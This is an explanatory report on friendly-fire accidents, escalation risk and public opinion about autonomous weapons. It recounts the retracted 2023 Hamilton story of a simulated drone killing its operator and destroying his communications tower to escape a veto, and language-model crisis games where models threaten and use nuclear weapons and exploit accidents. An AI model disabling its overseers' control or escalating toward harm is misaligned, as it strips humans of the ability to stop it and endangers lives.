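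friendly tracks × misclassification rate × share of errors that crews miss

Suppose a system follows 40,000 friendly tracks and mistakes 1 in 10,000 for a threat. That makes four false alarms. If crews fail to recognize half of them as false, they will wrongly engage two aircraft.

The rates are invented, but the number of tracks is realistic. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of the Iraq war and nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. If the software classified 99.99 percent of those flights correctly, it would still raise about four false alarms. A crew that believed every alarm, including those for the nine real missiles, would be right only 69 percent of the time. In the actual war, two of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

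Two wrongful shootdowns per war is an average. If errors are independent, about one war in seven at these rates would have none, so a clean record like the Patriot's in 1991 is weak evidence of safety.

| Friendly tracks | Misclassified | Errors that crews miss | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Half | 2 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 10,000 | All | 4 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Half | 0.2 |
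| 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 | All | 0.4 |
| 400,000 | 1 in 100,000 | All | 4 |

In practice, the last two columns of inputs are not independent. Better software produces fewer false alarms, which makes crews more likely to trust the next one. If the software becomes ten times more accurate but crews stop catching its errors, wrongful engagements fall by a factor of five, from 2 to 0.4. If the force then uses the better system in ten times as much traffic, it has more wrongful engagements than it started with.

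Several Patriot units could observe the same flight, so the number of flights understates the number of chances for error. With some 60 units in the region, the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had seen every one of 40,000 flights, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per observation would have led to 240 wrongful engagements. The true rate must have been far lower, but it was still too high to prevent wrongful engagements. The board was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

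### When the crew misreads correct data

In the most deadly accident of this kind, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Yet the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, displays and weapons control, had collected accurate data on the airliner.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator picked up a military identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and reported the Airbus as an F-14, a fighter Iran flew from the same airfield. The Airbus was not sending that signal. The operator had set the IFF equipment to the airfield's distance, and the setting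 did not follow the airliner as it moved away, so the signal may have come from another aircraft.

A second error came when the Airbus was about 11 miles away. The officer in charge of tactical information reported that it was descending, but it was climbing, and it had passed 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. The crew also thought it was flying at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, and he decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

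The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that neither error had been critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker could also have been climbing. He had an interest in defending the captain, however, and Rogers might have hesitated if he had been told that the aircraft was climbing. If the chairman was right, correct readings would not have saved the airliner, because the ship would still have fired at an unknown aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer its radio calls.

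Time's *Blaming men not machines* sums up the first public verdict. The Pentagon officially held Iran mainly responsible, for attacking ships and letting an airliner fly into a battle. The chairman found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, and the defence secretary had a letter of censure withdrawn.

The chairman also wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, and further work to make the displays easier to use in a hurry. Aegis had the correct data, but the crew had to work out from changing numbers, in the middle of a gunfight, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted officers to confirm important reports, such as a sudden descent, before the captain acted on them.

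### Who took the blame in 2024 and 2026

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the early hours of 22 December 2024, after a night of attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces. The cruiser misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship missile and shot it down. The jet's two crew members saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected in time. A second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

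This time the equipment was faulty. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

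The Navy held the ship's commanding officer responsible. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes investigators calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025, 11 months before it released the investigation. Blaming him did not stop it from also spending more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and starting 15 training initiatives. But Breaking Defense reported the story to the public under the headline *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, which does not mention Aegis.

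People also make this mistake without an automated air-defence system. In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and reports attributed the error to a pilot. If so, the remedies are better training and coordination, and people had little reason to ask about AI. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that a pilot who had ejected in the Kuwaiti incident was shot down again over Iran about a month later, by a surface-to-air missile.

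Official blame has not depended on how much of the error was the machine's. In 1988 the crew misread accurate data, and nobody was found culpable. In 2003 the Patriots classified aircraft as missiles, and Central Command punished nobody. The Gettysburg's captain lost his command even though faulty equipment had misled his crew. The aircrew who survived the ship's missiles wanted accountability, and some of their accounts reached social media because they felt nobody was preventing a repeat.

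### The same error in a thousand drones

The calculation above assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true of weapons that share software. Suppose a force sends 1,000 drones with the same recognition model past its own vehicles on each mission, and each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. If the errors are independent, about one drone per mission will attack its own side.

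Now suppose all the errors have a single cause, such as a new camouflage net that makes the model misidentify targets. The net is absent in 999 missions out of 1,000, and no wrongful attacks occur. In the other mission, all 1,000 drones attack wrongly. The average is still one wrongful attack per mission, but 100 trial missions would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and no operator could veto 1,000 attacks in time. Drones that share their detections might also reinforce the error, much as the Patriot units did in Central Command's account of the F/A-18.

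The Gettysburg case is a small real example of a shared fault. When the Navy looked into the ship's IFF trouble, it found the same software problem across its surface fleet. Engineers can write one correction for every copy of shared software, while an army has to retrain its crews one by one. But someone has to find the fault first, and on the Gettysburg that happened only after the shootdown.

There is no confirmed case of an AI-guided drone hitting its own side in 2025 or 2026, in combat or in a test, and the inquiries described here all concern other weapons. A lack of public cases would prove little, because such weapons are kept secret and an attack drone leaves little evidence. The Ukrainian company that leaves automatic fire out of its machine guns evidently considers the risk of hitting friendly troops serious.

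### Two stories about machines out of control

Some accidents prompt talk of killer robots that the facts do not support. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at South Africa's Lohatla training ground fired for an eighth of a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The gun was computerised, and within days people were speculating about its software. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* called the gun a robot in its headline, although it quoted an early statement that assumed a mechanical problem. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame.

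Technicians had just repaired the gun, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), and it was the soldiers' first day with live ammunition in the exercise. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, so a barrel that swung sideways would point at the neighbouring crews. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that a board of inquiry and the police both concluded in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical, and found neither a software fault nor human negligence. A soldiers' union had meanwhile demanded that the army withdraw all similar guns until independent experts had certified them, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). It is less clear what the army changed afterwards than it is in the American cases.

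The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator was not based on an accident. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. In his account, a drone in a simulation earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone lost the chance to score, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

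The society's published summary of the conference called this a "simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". Stratton and Kehrt write in The War Horse that social media filled with references to Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hamilton also said in his retraction that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* carries the correction above the original story.

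People understandably believed him, because he was the officer responsible for testing such systems and he described the events in the past tense. He also described a second episode, which made the first sound observed rather than imagined. In March, prominent technologists had signed an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, which made the story easier to believe. The War Zone reasonably asked in the first version of its article why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. The Air Force's denial did not settle the matter at once, since the site noted that a headquarters spokesperson might not know about an obscure test at one base.

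The fatal accidents in 1988, 2003 and 2007 killed 302 people in total. Investigators' explanations included overbroad threat criteria, a dead transponder, misread altitude figures and a mechanical fault in a gun. None of the accidents involved misalignment, of which Hamilton's drone is a textbook example because it pursues its score at the expense of what its trainers wanted.

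## Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war by accident?

Autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident, although no war is known to have started that way. Wargames and simulations have shown several ways an accident could escalate, but they are poor guides to how often governments would let that happen. Leaders still decide whether to respond with force, and they may hold back if they have lost only a drone.

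### Three routes to a war nobody wanted

Inadvertent escalation here means that a conflict starts or grows although no leader intended it. Some military writers, such as those at NDU Press (2023), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, call escalation "inadvertent" only when someone acted on purpose without meaning to provoke the other side. They call it "accidental" when the triggering event was itself unintended. This section uses "inadvertent" for both.

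One way an autonomous weapon could start or widen a war is by attacking the wrong target. A drone on patrol might mistake a rival's crewed ship for a legitimate target and kill some of its sailors, and their government would have to respond to what looked like a deliberate act. When Patriot missile systems hit allied aircraft in 2003, the mistake was never likely to start a war. The same error against a rival would be more dangerous, though Iran did not go to war with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

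Automated systems on two sides can also react to each other faster than people can step in. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions fears of such "flash wars", a term that recalls the flash crashes of automated stock trading. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for human control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, warned that people might then lose control of escalation.

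In the remaining route, software could misinform leaders in a crisis without any autonomous weapon being involved. For instance, a warning system might show missiles that do not exist, or a language model might recommend a nuclear threat to staff who trust it too much.

### Two patrol fleets

Suppose two rival countries each keep ten uncrewed patrol boats near a disputed line at sea. Both have given their boats the same rules, and each rule looks like reasonable self-defence:

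- Lock a targeting radar onto any rival boat that comes within two kilometres.
- If a rival's targeting radar locks on, jam it.
- If a boat that close jams the radar, fire at it.
- If the fleet loses a boat, fire at every rival boat in range.

One night a navigation unit fails.

1. *Second 0.* A northern boat drifts to within 1.9 kilometres of a southern one.
2. *Second 1.* The southern boat locks its targeting radar onto the stray.
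3. *Second 3.* The northern boat jams the radar.
4. *Second 5.* The southern boat fires a missile, which flies at 300 metres a second.
5. *Second 11.* The missile destroys the northern boat.
6. *Second 13.* The other nine northern boats fire at the southern fleet, about six kilometres away.
7. *Second 33.* The missiles arrive, and the southern boats that survive fire back.

Within a minute both countries have lost most of their boats, even though every boat followed its rules and nobody chose to fight. An officer who got an alert at second 1 and needed a minute to understand it would find the exchange already over.

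A human check at step 4 would stop it. If the southern boat needed approval for its first shot, an officer would see a lone boat drifting without firing, and could refuse. A delay might also work if the northern boat left during it. The northern boat is only 100 metres inside the limit, so at ten metres a second it could leave in about ten seconds, plus the time it takes to turn. If its rules required it to steer away from a radar that locks on, and the southern boat waited 30 seconds before firing, the northern boat would be outside the limit by then.

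If only the north has a human check, it comes at step 6. The north has lost a boat by then, but an officer can still decide against firing back. Either country can therefore stop the escalation alone. Experts who played a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion. Breaking Defense reports that they thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused them, or agreed and then broke them. CNAS (2024) suggests that the United States and China could base such rules on existing maritime and air safety agreements.

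Waiting for approval to fire adds risk when the attack is real. The southern missile needed six seconds to reach its target, so a boat that waited a minute for approval could be sunk before it fired. Commanders who fear a first strike will be tempted to remove the check. They risk less by keeping it on a cheap boat with nobody aboard than on a destroyer with a crew of 300.

The exchange by itself also kills no one. It becomes a war only if a government responds with crewed forces or has already given larger weapons the same standing permission to fire.

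### A wargame with automated forces

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States and its allies in a future where all of them had large automated forces. RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published an account of the moves in the wargame. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous to show resolve. China only watched. Its AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the bewildered American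 players saw no point in it. After the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt for submarines, China shot them down.

Nobody had died until the American and Japanese players decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

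Speed is a weaker explanation for these moves than RAND's summary suggests. The blockade confused the Americans because they couldn't tell what it was for, and a slower blockade would have confused them as much. The attacks on uncrewed craft may have seemed low-risk to China because nobody was aboard. People gave the order that caused the first deaths.

RAND's analysts thought escalation was less likely, and misjudgements less harmful, when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting than when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. In the game, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the safer mix and China to the more dangerous one, though the safer mix also left the initiative with China. This was one exploratory game, and other players might have ended it after the cargo ship incident.

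### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Long before chatbots, the US military tried replacing human wargamers with computer models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that play became more "rational" and nuclear use in the games went up.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

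Two years later, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

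Every game involved nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. King's College London, where Payne works, announced that tactical weapons were used in 95 percent of games, which fits those rates if it counted use by either side. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

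All-out nuclear war was rare. It occurred in three games, two of them because of a rule meant to imitate miscommunication and technical failure. Under this rule, Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of the two games and a large but limited campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. These two accidents account for GPT-5.2's entire 14 percent rate of all-out war in Payne's results. The paper is inconsistent about the second game, in which GPT-5.2 chose the limited campaign according to the main text but all-out war according to a footnote.

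The accident rule is still one of the more useful parts of the experiment for understanding accidental war. An accident was catastrophic only when a model had already chosen to escalate to near the top of the list. The models also tended to treat their own accidents as opportunities. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and that this gave it a temporary advantage to exploit.

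The press mostly treated the results as a fact about AI, as in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He worried instead that the models already advise human strategists. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but none of those promises covers the analysis a leader reads before deciding.

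Two studies from August 2026 make it hard to conclude that AI models have a general tendency to favor nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision, presented as a move in a board game. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Five models launched in nearly every condition. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with an English prompt but 17 percent with the same prompt in Japanese. In another scenario, where its side was already winning, instructing it to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent, with the prompt still in English.

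*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. Two international relations specialists wrote its 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers were nuclear, but almost all of those were threats. Every model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its answers.

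GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leads a superpower for up to 40 turns | 17 percent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, but defeat becomes final on a set turn | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation, told that its leaders expect a win | 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on language and scenario |
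| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Under 2 percent of answers |

The same model can seem peaceful in one situation and aggressive in another, so a claim about its general willingness to use nuclear weapons means little unless it specifies the situation. This instability may be worse for a military staff than steady aggression, which they could at least learn to discount. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five answers to an identical prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An adviser who asked only once could not tell that asking again might produce different advice.

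The models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 percent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

### What simulated play can show about governments

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, criticize the conclusions people drew from Payne's experiment. They call it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames. Wargames are used to study how people judge a situation under pressure, while games between models produce data about the models. The most valuable part of a wargame is often the discussion afterwards, when players explain their thinking.

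They also doubt that the escalation is surprising. Models learn from strategists' published writing, which has much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence gives them reason to publicly overstate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, while they keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible but untested. Payne's instructions may also have contributed, since they described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

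Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people directly. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first recommended how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, each team planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. The experts' responses depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep things as they were. How they wanted to use the weapon did not detectably depend on whether the briefing described it as accurate or inaccurate, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a small effect.

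Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams. The oldest, GPT-3.5, statistically matched the experts on 16 of 21 possible actions, while the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Telling the models that every player was a pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. Because the models didn't respond to the players' personalities, they can't stand in for a cabinet in which one stubborn minister might change the outcome.

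Games with human players also have limits, partly because the players know that nobody will die and that no election depends on their choice. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) warns analysts against reusing combat games to answer political questions, such as how to control escalation, because the two kinds of question need different information. RAND's game can show that a sequence of moves makes sense to experienced people, and Payne's can show that a particular model will threaten nuclear war under a deadline, but neither gives the probability that a government would do the same.

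### Leaders, retaliation and lost drones

The main argument against accidental war is that a government still has to choose to go to war. If two countries' autonomous weapons sink each other's boats, their leaders usually have hours or days to decide how to respond. If the boats had no crews, there are no deaths to add to the pressure to retaliate.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and tested it in wargames. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) describes the 2017 version, in which he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Every team learned that a fictional country had shot down an American aircraft. Four teams were told it was a drone, and the other three were told it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that its four crew members were dead.

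All three teams that had lost a crew approved strikes on the other country's forces, and two also sent troops to recover the bodies and the wreckage. The four teams that had lost a drone were much more restrained and often discussed the loss flippantly. Even if none of them had approved strikes, a split that clean would occur by chance about once in 35 tries. The direction of the result is believable, but seven teams are too few to estimate its size.

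A real case followed two years later, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off shortly before they were due. He said that the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone, and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The World (2022) concludes that the lack of a crew kept the incident from leading to a broader war.

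That is probably right, but the United States still came within minutes of striking Iran. The drone's lack of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to shoot it down. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard.

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise notes that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they make it look less risky. The overall risk of war depends on both how often clashes happen and how likely each one is to escalate. For example, if two crewed aircraft are shot down over a decade and each loss has a 10 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war is 19 percent. If drones replace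 them and ten are shot down, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the chance is 18 percent, because the extra incidents nearly cancel out the lower risk from each.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect the second effect to outweigh the first. They think armies that risk few soldiers will start more wars because voters at home will object less. Better software would not help, they argue, because more capable weapons would put even fewer soldiers at risk. They want governments to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield. This proposal is uncomfortable because it relies on the risk of soldiers' deaths to deter their leaders from starting wars.

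The restraint countries show when they lose machines also offers little protection if an autonomous weapon attacks people by mistake. If an autonomous drone sinks a crewed ship, the country that lost the ship is in the same position as Lin-Greenberg's three angry teams. Its leaders may not believe the attack was a mistake, and the drone's owner may be unable to prove that it was.

### Near misses that few people saw

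Nuclear forces have already come close to the third kind of accident, in which software misinforms the people in charge. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario got into the live warning system, and screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Air Force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

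Those officers had a second, independent source, which the reviewers of the Minab target list lacked. Reporters had the story within days, but a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Carter about the tremendous danger of such errors stayed secret for decades. The Americans built a separate testing site so that test data could no longer reach the live system. This fixed the cause of the 1979 alarm, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar set off more false alarms.

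The Soviet case stayed secret much longer. On 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, and he reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

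Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as real, so the common claim that he saved the world goes beyond the evidence. The false alarm was still a serious near miss. Soviet engineers worked on the satellite system, and Petrov was reprimanded for failing to keep his log. Many people in Europe and America were marching against nuclear weapons that year, but they did not hear about the incident because it became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

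A near miss with autonomous weapons could go unnoticed just as easily. If the southern officer refuses the shot at second 5, there is no wreck and nobody dies. The northern navy has a classified fault report about a navigation unit, and the southern navy may never learn how close its boat came to firing.

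## What do people think of machines that kill?

When polled, most people disapprove of weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. This doesn't show that they worry about these weapons, because the pollster has raised the subject and answering takes little effort. For an incident to work as a warning shot, people would have to raise the subject themselves and keep caring about it after the news coverage ended. Pollsters have measured disapproval many times but have hardly measured that kind of concern.

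### Polls from 2017 to 2026

The most quoted figures come from surveys that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that an average of 61 percent of adults in 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21 percent supported it, and 17 percent had no opinion. Ipsos questioned 20,505 people between November 2020 and January 2021, a few months before the UN report on Libya made headlines.

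The earlier rounds had similar results. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), 56 percent of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war in January 2017, and 61 percent did in late 2018. Ipsos told respondents that these weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, and then asked how they felt about their use in war.

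According to The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong*, India was the only country in the 2021 results where supporters outnumbered opponents, and opposition was highest in Sweden, at 76 percent. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots stressed that majorities also objected in countries developing such weapons, including Russia (58 percent), the United States (55 percent), and China and Israel (both 53 percent). All these figures describe opinion at the end of 2020.

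A newer survey makes the public look more permissive. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had Ipsos question 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, the month before the strike on Minab. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". But only in Britain was the average below the midpoint of 4, and even there it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.)

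The older question was about lethal weapons in war, while the new one described a defensive system that destroys enemy units, which is easier to accept. The new scale also let undecided people pick a number in the middle. Because of these differences, the results do not show that opposition has disappeared since 2021.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that worry about AI and worry about weapons are only loosely connected. Respondents who saw AI as risky, such as a possible threat to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military uses. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings whatever the question. That could also be why support rose with confidence in international rules, another result the researchers had not expected.

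Moral objections to machines that kill were almost unrelated to support for military AI as a whole. They did lower support for the fully autonomous system, but respondents' views on whether AI benefits society predicted that support about four times as strongly.

American opinion also depends on what rivals do. In 2025 Gallup found that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that US defence officials describe the competition with China in similar terms.

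Several polls in early 2026 followed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, 53 percent said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported larger majorities. Both polls asked about surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons together, so it is hard to say how much of the support came from fear of the weapons.

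Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,541 registered voters that began eight days after the strike on Minab. Nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, but the poll was about the contract dispute, and some of those voters may have just disliked Hegseth. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about autonomous weapons before and after either Minab or the disclosure about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, so it is unclear whether either event changed opinion.

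### How firm is the opposition?

Campaigners cite polls partly because of the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that a weapon most people reject would violate the clause. This made it important to know how firmly people hold their views.

*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) found that about 55 percent of Americans surveyed opposed the weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a version of Carpenter's question but told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them. Opposition fell in each case. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms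 suddenly went away when other countries were developing the weapons.

Carpenter disputed his reading in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that a question without context mixes people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general. Both have a point, since her question measures people's first reaction and his measures how that reaction changes once someone makes a case for the weapon. Politicians and manufacturers will make that case, so his result is probably the better guide to public opinion in a real debate. Both surveys are about a decade old or older and measured American opinion before AI drones were in the news every week.

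*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) reports the most detailed experiment, which followed the same team's *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remotely piloted drone or one that picks its own target. The researchers varied what people read about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

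The paper reports its effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one. The last three shares in this table are rough estimates calculated from those ratios.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7 percent |
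| Equal for both drones | 2 times higher | About 13 percent |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10 times higher | About 61 percent |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times higher, which may be chance | About 66 percent |

A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to turn the tiny minority who preferred the machine into a majority. About a third of people still preferred the pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians, so some of the opposition does not depend on accuracy.

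The experiment probably overstates how easily opinion would shift in real life. Respondents read the error rates as established facts from earlier operations, but the public would hear them from an army or a manufacturer and might not believe them. Respondents also had to pick one of the two drones, so the 7 percent figure is weak evidence of how many would have preferred no strike at all.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later ran a similar experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* says information about risk had much the same effect in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support was highest in China.

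### Disapproval without alarm

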